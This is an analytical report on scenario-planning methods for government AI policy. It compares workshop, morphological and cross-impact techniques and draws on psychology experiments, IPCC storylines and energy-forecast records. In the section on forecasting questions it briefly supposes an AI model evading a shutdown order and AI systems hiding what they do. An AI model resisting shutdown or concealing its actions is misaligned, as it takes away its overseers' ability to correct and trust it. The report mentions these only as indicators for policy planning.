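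The most encouraging result comes from *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), which compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants chose a fishery policy to balance income against the environment, using a computer display randomly set to show either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups found policies with high expected value equally often, but the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases. Only 5 per cent of the options were robust to the worst cases, according to *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017). *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), a report of a talk by Gong's co-author Andrew Parker, lists 18 of the 79 possible policies as having relatively high expected value, five of which also did well across a wide range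 of futures.

Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios made decisions worse. They gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for six products and asked them to forecast the following week's demand and decide how much to produce. Two-thirds of the students also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. The average forecast error was about 17 units without scenarios and 24 with them, and production decisions were further from optimal with scenarios. Students given scenarios seem to have focused on whichever one matched the latest data point and discounted the other. Scenarios also didn't eliminate overconfidence. In all but 6 of 408 cases, the students' answers implied that demand varied less than it did.

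These two results conflict less than they seem to. Demand in Goodwin's experiment fluctuated at random around a constant 125 units, so the scenarios could only distract the students. The fishery's possible futures did differ. The transition to transformative AI is more like the fishery in this respect, but Gong's participants had a computer to show them how each policy would perform, and the unit's minister will not have one. The students' mistake could easily recur in AI policy, for instance if a minister reads the scenarios in the week of an impressive new model and gives Race too much weight. The unit could ask the minister for scores twice, a few weeks apart.

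Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. For example, a plan that keeps the power on at 900 of 1,000 hospitals sounds better than one that leaves 100 without power. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found less framing bias among 252 graduate management students who used scenario planning. They also found better decisions than with traditional planning tools, though Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions.

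People are harder to persuade to change strategy when their current one has worked. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Imagining different futures for their industry made players more likely to switch, but the effect was weaker for those who had done very well with the old strategy. A ministry that has monitored AI for years without a disaster may be in this position.

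In 2006, the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center considered three scenarios written by a team chosen from outside the leadership. In one, the centre linked NASA with commercial and international partners. The leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat and wrote their own, because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, according to Chermack and colleagues, who cite a case study by González and Heracleous. The centre later adopted much of the partnership idea. The scenarios may have prepared the leaders for it, but the growth of commercial spaceflight could also have persuaded them.

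### With or without probabilities

Parker's reason for leaving probabilities out at first is that if a group has to agree on them before it discusses options, members who dislike the numbers may reject the whole exercise. A mere possibility is less threatening. But he warns that scenarios without probabilities can falsely seem equally likely, and that people may need likelihoods when they choose. Readers may also supply their own probability, as many did when they took the title of *AI 2027* for the date its writers expected.

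The unit's four scenarios show how much this matters. Each scenario in the table represents a group of futures, and together the groups cover every possibility. The chances of automated research and of inadequate alignment come from the cross-impact example. We assume that rivalry is three times as likely as cooperation if AI automates research. We also simplify by using one scenario's payoffs for its whole group.

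| | Race | Thaw | Calm | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | automated | automated | human-led | human-led |
| **What defines the group** | US–China rivalry | US–China cooperation | adequate alignment | inadequate alignment |
| **Chance** | 30% | 10% | 42% | 18% |
| *Payoff of monitoring* | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| *Payoff of emergency capacity* | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| *Payoff of binding limits* | 3 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

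The same four scenarios can lead a minister to any of the three options, depending on how the minister treats their probabilities. A minister who sees no probabilities and treats the scenarios as equally likely will choose binding limits, which average 6.25 against 5.75 for emergency capacity. One who sees the probabilities and plans only for the likeliest scenario, Calm, will choose monitoring. If each scenario is weighted by its probability, emergency capacity is best, with an average of 5.9, followed by binding limits at 5.3 and monitoring at 4.1.

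The experiments do not settle the dispute. Only Gong's forecast group saw explicit likelihoods, and the likelihoods did not appear to help. But the two displays also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding probabilities to scenarios.

The unit could instead show which probabilities would change the decision. If the chance of automated research stays at 40 per cent, binding limits become the best option once the chance of Thaw exceeds 18 per cent. The minister then has to judge only whether cooperation is more likely than that. Lempert describes a precedent from the Colorado River, where the US Bureau of Reclamation tested its water management against more than 24,000 futures. One chart had the probability of business as usual on one axis and the probability of the most demanding scenario on the other. It marked where current management was enough and where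 more drastic policies might be necessary. People who disagreed about the probabilities could each find their own estimates on the chart.

Average payoffs can still hide a small chance of permanent loss of control, so the unit should report that chance separately, however it handles the other probabilities.

### Questions that tell the scenarios apart

Nobody can score a forecast of the Drift scenario, because people could argue for years about whether it had happened. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed giving each scenario a cluster of forecasting questions, each with a deadline and a clear answer. One answer reveals little, but several together can show which scenario the world is moving towards. Forecasters' estimates may start to shift even before the deadlines.

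The unit could use these three questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028. The percentages are illustrative chances of a "yes" in each scenario.

| Question | Race | Thaw | Calm | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR estimate that a leading company is making AI progress at least four times as fast as the baseline in METR's October 2026 assessment? | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Will the United States and China sign an AI agreement that lets each check the other's compliance? | 5% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
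| Will a developer publicly withdraw a released model because it evaded a shutdown order? | 40% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Suppose the answer on pace is no and the answer on withdrawal is yes. To update the chance of Drift, the unit multiplies its original chance by the chance of each answer: 0.18 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.081. The products for all four scenarios add up to 0.167, so the new chance of Drift is 0.081/0.167, or 49 per cent. Binding limits now average 6.3 and emergency capacity 5.9. Neither answer alone would have changed the best option. The calculation assumes that, within each scenario, one answer doesn't affect the chance of the other.

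The unit should interpret a "no" on withdrawal with particular care, because it could mean that no model evaded a shutdown order, that a developer concealed an evasion, or that nobody noticed one. The unit would learn least from this question if AI systems were good at hiding what they do, so it should pair the question with independent tests.

The end-of-2028 deadline is also a problem because in Race the unit might have to act well before then. It could ask the same questions with a deadline every six months and follow the forecasts in between. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight. They also advise matching the type of warning sign to the type of policy. Help for displaced workers can be based on observed job losses, but security measures should be based on what AI systems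 can do in tests, before anyone deploys them. The unit should therefore not wait for a blackout before asking for emergency powers.

### When readers react to a scenario

Publishing a scenario can change the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. Chip companies then adopted it as a target, and the industry's planning documents used it as a baseline. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to keep up or fall behind. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could likewise attract money and talent that speed it up, or prompt regulation that slows it down.

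Some evidence suggests that AI scenarios reach people in power. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause too. His remarks show that the scenario reached him, but not that it changed policy. Scenarios have had a clearer effect on planning in Britain, where the health department built its own exercise around three of the government's five AI scenarios.

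Vance's answer also suggests how a warning about a race could encourage one. If the unit published only Race, officials in both countries might take it as evidence that the other side will never stop. Publishing Thaw beside it would at least show what an agreement could achieve. Before publishing, the unit could also give a draft to people playing the two governments and the AI companies, and ask what each would do after reading it.

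A published scenario is hard to grade because people may change what they do after reading it. If the race described in Race never happens, the scenario may have been wrong, or it may have prompted an agreement that prevented the race. Before publishing, the unit can write down which decisions it hopes to influence and what it expects each decision-maker to do without the scenario. Later it can ask those people what they read and whether it affected their choice.

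## Comparing what the three schools produce

Planners can compare the sets of scenarios that different methods produce from the same material, though nobody can yet check scenarios of an AI transition against what happened. The government unit has tried every method on some or all of its five drivers. To compare the results, it needs to know the best option in each of the 32 combinations, but it has scored only five scenarios so far. The following illustrative rule agrees with all five.

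Monitoring fails in the 12 combinations that have inadequate alignment and either automated research or high AI autonomy in critical systems. In these 12, binding limits are best if the US and Chinese governments will cooperate, and emergency capacity is best if they are rivals. In the other 20, emergency capacity is best where autonomy is high, and monitoring where it is low. Emergency capacity is therefore best in 14 combinations, monitoring in 12 and binding limits in six.

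### Four sets from the same drivers

The workshop produced the scenarios Race, Thaw, Tangle and Calm. Morphological analysis, the step in La Prospective that combines the drivers' states, left 24 combinations after the unit dropped eight. Four combinations passed the consistency test of cross-impact balances, a method that can replace morphological analysis. For probabilistic modified trends, the table uses the four most likely outlines from the cross-impact analysis, which covered only three drivers. Coverage is how many of the 40 possible pairs of states from two different drivers appear in the set.

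| | Intuitive logics | La Prospective | Cross-impact balances | Probabilistic modified trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios** | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| **Internal consistency** | writers' judgement | no two states conflict | other drivers support every state | probabilities are coherent |
| **Coverage** | 30 | 39 | 32 | 9 |
| **Options that are best somewhere** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| **Judgements needed** | 22 | 73 | 20 | 6 |
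| **Weak point in traceability** | 12 choices off the record | one rule removes 8 combinations | one sign can empty the set | two drivers left out |

Ten of the workshop's 22 judgements placed five clusters by impact and predictability. The writers made the other 12 when they filled in three more drivers in each quadrant. La Prospective took 20 influence scores, 12 scores for the power of four actors over one another, 40 pairings and one exclusion rule. Cross-impact balances would need 80 scores instead of 20 if the unit scored every state separately. Cross-impact analysis would need 15 probabilities to cover all five drivers. The table omits trend-impact analysis, which took about ten judgements, because it gave a range of dates for one driver instead of a set of combinations.

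Wider coverage did not make a scenario set more useful for the decision. The cross-impact balances set covers more pairings than the workshop set, but binding limits are not the best option in any of its scenarios, so a unit that saw only this set would probably give up on a treaty. In the two most dangerous outlines from the cross-impact analysis, the unit can't choose between emergency capacity and binding limits, because the choice depends on US–China relations.

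If the unit picked the option that was best most often, it would choose emergency capacity using the first three sets. Using the cross-impact analysis, it would choose monitoring, which is best in futures with a total probability of 57 per cent, although emergency capacity ranked higher when the unit weighted payoffs by probability.

None of the four sets includes a future like Drift, with slow research, inadequate alignment and high autonomy. The workshop and the morphological analysis excluded it because of assumptions about slow research, the cross-impact balances because of their scores, and the cross-impact analysis because it had a low probability. Four methods can therefore all omit a future without giving any independent reason to think it impossible.

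This comparison illustrates how the methods work but is not evidence for any of them, because the drivers, scores and payoffs are invented. A different writer or a different sign in the matrix would have changed the results.

### The IPCC's storylines under cross-impact balances

If the unit tested its workshop scenarios with its cross-impact matrix, only Race would pass. Climate researchers have run this kind of test on scenarios that were in use. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published four storylines about population, the economy and energy, from which six modelling teams developed 40 emissions scenarios. The panel called all the scenarios equally valid and gave no probabilities.

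Schweizer and Kriegler's *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012) used cross-impact balances to score these storylines and a very large number of other combinations. It found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set under-represented one type of future with very high carbon emissions. Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, which describes her doctoral work on the same scenarios, adds that such high-carbon futures were perfectly consistent and remained so under most changes to the scores. Some might have higher emissions than anything the panel had discussed.

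The result is good evidence that experienced scenario writers can overlook a consistent future that matters for policy. Carlsen and colleagues, who measured how far apart the same storylines were, also found that the set could have been more diverse. But both findings concern a single set, and a consistent future is not necessarily a likely one. Schweizer points out that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the panel considered. This match is not a successful forecast, because the observations she cites date from 2006 to 2008 and she finished her work in 2010.

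Schweizer interprets low consistency as a sign that a scenario describes an unstable or transitional state instead of a long-term trend. Preferring stable futures makes sense for emissions over a century, but an AI transition is itself unstable, so the unit has more reason to keep scenarios that fail the consistency test. She also found that the lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent once she assumed stronger global environmental policy. A set of scenarios that leaves out policy, as the British government's AI scenarios leave out new British measures, could therefore make a good outcome look less coherent than it is.

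Cross-impact balances can't add a future that nobody described. The IPCC left out scenarios of social and economic breakdown, reasoning that emissions might be low in them and that people would have more immediate problems than the climate. This is defensible in a report on emissions, but a group that reasoned the same way about AI would leave out loss of control.

In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) assessed the reanalysis and concluded that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios. He also warned that the scores reflect the worldviews of the people who fill in the table, and that the formal procedure can hide this.

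*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2014) makes a philosophical case for cross-impact balances. Lloyd and Schweizer distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that scenario methods for climate research should satisfy all seven, because the climate exists independently of the people who study it. They consider cross-impact balances more objective than intuitive logics in several of these senses, partly because outsiders can see and revise each judgement. But their argument is about how people reach and share judgements, so it doesn't show that the resulting scenarios are more accurate. Schweizer also has a stake in the method as co-author of the reanalysis.

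### Energy scenarios and what happened

Energy planners have used forecasts and scenarios long enough to compare them with events. Schweizer reports that past long-term forecasts of American energy demand were on average nearly 75 per cent too high. She blames overconfidence, and tried to counter it by listing reasons why American electricity demand in 2050 could be extremely high or extremely low. Widespread use of long-range plug-in hybrid cars could add about 40 per cent to a simple extrapolation, while greater efficiency could cut expected demand by 40 per cent. The official projections had a much narrower range, though they ran only to 2030, so less variation would be expected.

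The unit could do this for its own trend in a day. Before anyone fits a curve, it would write down the best reasons why AI might take over AI research within a year and why it might not do so by 2035. A wide range of dates is more likely to include the right one, but it is useful only if the unit then asks which option is best at each end.

Lopez and colleagues compared scenarios from the International Energy Agency with actual energy use up to 2022. Some of these scenarios followed current policies, while others were normative and showed how the world could meet goals such as those of the Paris Agreement. In *Hits and Misses*, a commentary on their data, Pielke points to large gaps between the normative scenarios and reality for both solar and nuclear power, and asks whether policy, technology, economics or flawed scenarios caused them. The gaps alone can't settle this, because if governments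 never adopted the policies in a normative scenario, it may still have been right about what those policies would achieve. A group using La Prospective should therefore list the actions its desired future depends on, so that a later reader can check separately whether people took them and whether they worked.

Britain also has a long record of energy scenarios. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues looked back at how organisations had chosen scenarios and whether those scenarios captured the changes that followed. The choices reflected the debates of the time, so some issues got a lot of attention and others little. The paper recommends using several organisations, methods and scenarios, and thinking more about structural changes, such as a shift in who governs the energy system, instead of concentrating on uncertain numbers in a model.

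AI scenarios could easily have the same problem, since their writers read the same news and the sets often share contributors, as the Canadian, British and European ones do. The unit could ask at least one group with no connection to these projects to write its own set before reading theirs.

The Tyndall Centre's *Lessons from two decades of energy scenario development* (2026) describes a workshop in February 2026 at which ten British energy and climate experts discussed why outcomes had differed from past scenarios. Such discussions can suggest explanations, but experts who know the outcome may remember it as more predictable than it was. Laugs and Moll (2016) conclude from a meta-analysis of energy scenarios that, without consistent standards for building scenarios, it is also hard to tell how much of the possible range the existing ones cover.

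Grading is also difficult when a scenario has the right idea but no clear date. Jefferson (2022) recounts that, from 1974, Shell's scenarios included the use of solar energy. A reader could praise Shell for considering solar power so early or criticise it for being decades ahead of the market. The unit can prevent this argument by writing down what should happen in each scenario and by what date.

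### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have given the same real problem to comparable groups, assigned them at random to the three schools, and compared the results. The experiments on readers compared scenarios with forecasts or with no scenarios. A few case studies report that cross-impact balances produced futures that intuitive logics groups missed, but researchers are more likely to publish such a comparison when the newer method does well.

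One reason for the lack of tests, according to Crawford, is that planners usually tailor the process to each client, and the methods, periods and settings vary from project to project. An organisation that reports success can't tell whether it came from the method, the facilitator or the attention its managers gave to the future.

Research on computing has not filled the gap. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, screened 555 records from a major computing library and reviewed the 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and 20 of those were from 2022 or later. Researchers used scenarios for five main purposes, including learning what people need from a technology and anticipating its risks, but none of the five was to find out which scenario method works best.

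The unit could run a small test itself by giving four teams the same briefing. Three teams would each use a different school's method, and the fourth would repeat one of those methods to show how much two teams differ when they use the same one. Without the fourth team, the unit could mistake one team's peculiarities for an effect of its method. Such a test could compare coverage, diversity and traceability within weeks, though not accuracy.

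### Disagreement about the basic dynamics

Unlike energy experts, who disagree about costs and policies, AI experts disagree about what drives the whole process, as the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* shows.

Ross keeps such views apart by giving each its own table of influences, which stays fixed along the whole pathway. The analyst then looks for outcomes that recur under every table. Ross separates differences between views from one-off shocks and from doubts about individual scores, because a single band of outcomes would show how much the results vary but not why. Analysts have to be careful to vary these separately. In Ross's own example, the size of the shocks changes along with the table, so the differences in outcomes can't be attributed to the worldview alone.

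The unit can try this on its cross-impact matrix. In the original, automated research supports high autonomy in critical systems with a score of +3. Someone who thinks adoption depends on business conditions rather than capability might change this to 0. The same four combinations still pass the consistency test, so both sides can use one set. But reversing the effect of automated research on US–China relations, as the unit found earlier, leaves no consistent combination. The unit should therefore spend its experts' time on how governments would react, even if people argue more about adoption.

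### Methods against the clock

The evidence on AI can change while planners are still working. The Centre for Future Generations project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team shared its first draft with experts in September and held feedback sessions in November, but some comments arrived only between January and April. It updated the text for new developments, including competitive open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the latest changes had no structured outside review. The team warns that the expected path of AI can change substantially within one or two months.

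The last column gives a rough idea of how much can change if METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete continues to hold.

| Work | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| MICMAC analysis of drivers | 3–6 months | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| Centre for Future Generations scenarios | 8 months | 4.7 times |
| Futuribles' most thorough technique | 4–12 months | 2.2 to 10 times |
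| Storylines combined with computer models, in environmental research | 2 years or more | 100 times or more |

An intuitive logics workshop lasts only a day but can take about as much of experts' time as scoring by a MICMAC panel. The Canadian workshop's 30 or so participants gave about 30 working days between them, not counting the organisers' work preparing the scenarios beforehand. A MICMAC panel of 12 needs 24 to 36 working days for the scoring. For cross-impact balances, a climate study with 13 factors and three states each needed 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 scores. Experts at its workshops gave 108 in an hour or less, so the scoring would take about 13 hours in all. Choosing the factors, finding the experts and settling disagreements take much longer.

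Some of these outputs go out of date faster than others. A new AI model can change the unit's estimate of when AI will automate research, but it rarely changes which organisations own the power grid or what a treaty would have to cover. The unit can review its list of drivers and actors once a year, its influence scores every few months, and its trends and probabilities every month. It needs to rewrite a story only when an update changes the best option or makes the story's opening events impossible.

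### Two ways to combine the methods

*Methoden der Zukunfts- und Szenarioanalyse* (2022), an overview from the Berlin futures institute IZT, sorts scenario techniques into those based on trends, formal systems and creative storytelling. It also covers combining these techniques with other methods. The main danger in doing so is that information gets lost or changes meaning between methods, so each handover needs a check.

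A unit with about a month could begin with a workshop and then search for failures:

| Step | Check before the next step |
|---|---|
| 1. A varied group lists drivers and works backwards from the failure of each option | The list includes every driver that could change the best option |
| 2. Analysts form all combinations and mark the best option in each | They have a written reason for every combination they removed |
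| 3. The unit picks four combinations, including one in which its favourite option fails | Every state of every driver appears at least once |
| 4. Sub-groups write the stories | An outsider who reads a story can name the intended driver states |
| 5. Experts estimate the probability of the group of futures that each story represents | The groups don't overlap and the probabilities add up to 1 |

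The check after step 3 would have revealed a gap in the set of scenarios the unit prepared for the minister. Together, Race, Thaw, Calm and Drift favour all three options, but all four scenarios have only a few developers. Giving Drift many developers raises the set's coverage from 26 to 29 pairings. The unit would then have to score Drift again, because the illustrative rule doesn't account for whether binding limits would still work when many companies have to obey them.

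The check after step 4 is meant to catch stories that no longer match their combinations, as happened with the slower stories from the Centre for Future Generations.

A unit with four to six months, and staff to keep the results up to date, could start from drivers and actors:

| Step | Check before the next step |
|---|---|
| 1. A panel scores the influence between drivers and maps the actors' aims and power | Low-ranked drivers stay if they can change the best option |
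| 2. The panel gives each influence a sign, with a separate table for each rival view | Every sign has a written reason |
| 3. A program finds the consistent combinations and the sequences between them | The unit puts back any inconsistent combination that could do irreversible harm |
| 4. Experts estimate probabilities for a few main events | The answers are coherent before a program adjusts them, and no possible future has a probability of zero |
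| 5. Analysts project the fastest-changing driver and link events to levels of the trend | The trend measures what the driver means |
| 6. Writers turn three to five combinations into stories with dates | The stories contain no decisive event that is missing from the earlier steps |

The handover from step 3 to step 4 is the easiest to get wrong, because neither the scores nor the shares of simulated runs are probabilities. The experts have to answer new questions about how likely the events are, without seeing which combinations the program ranked highest. At step 5, the unit still has to confirm that a trend in the length of software tasks is evidence about who does AI research.
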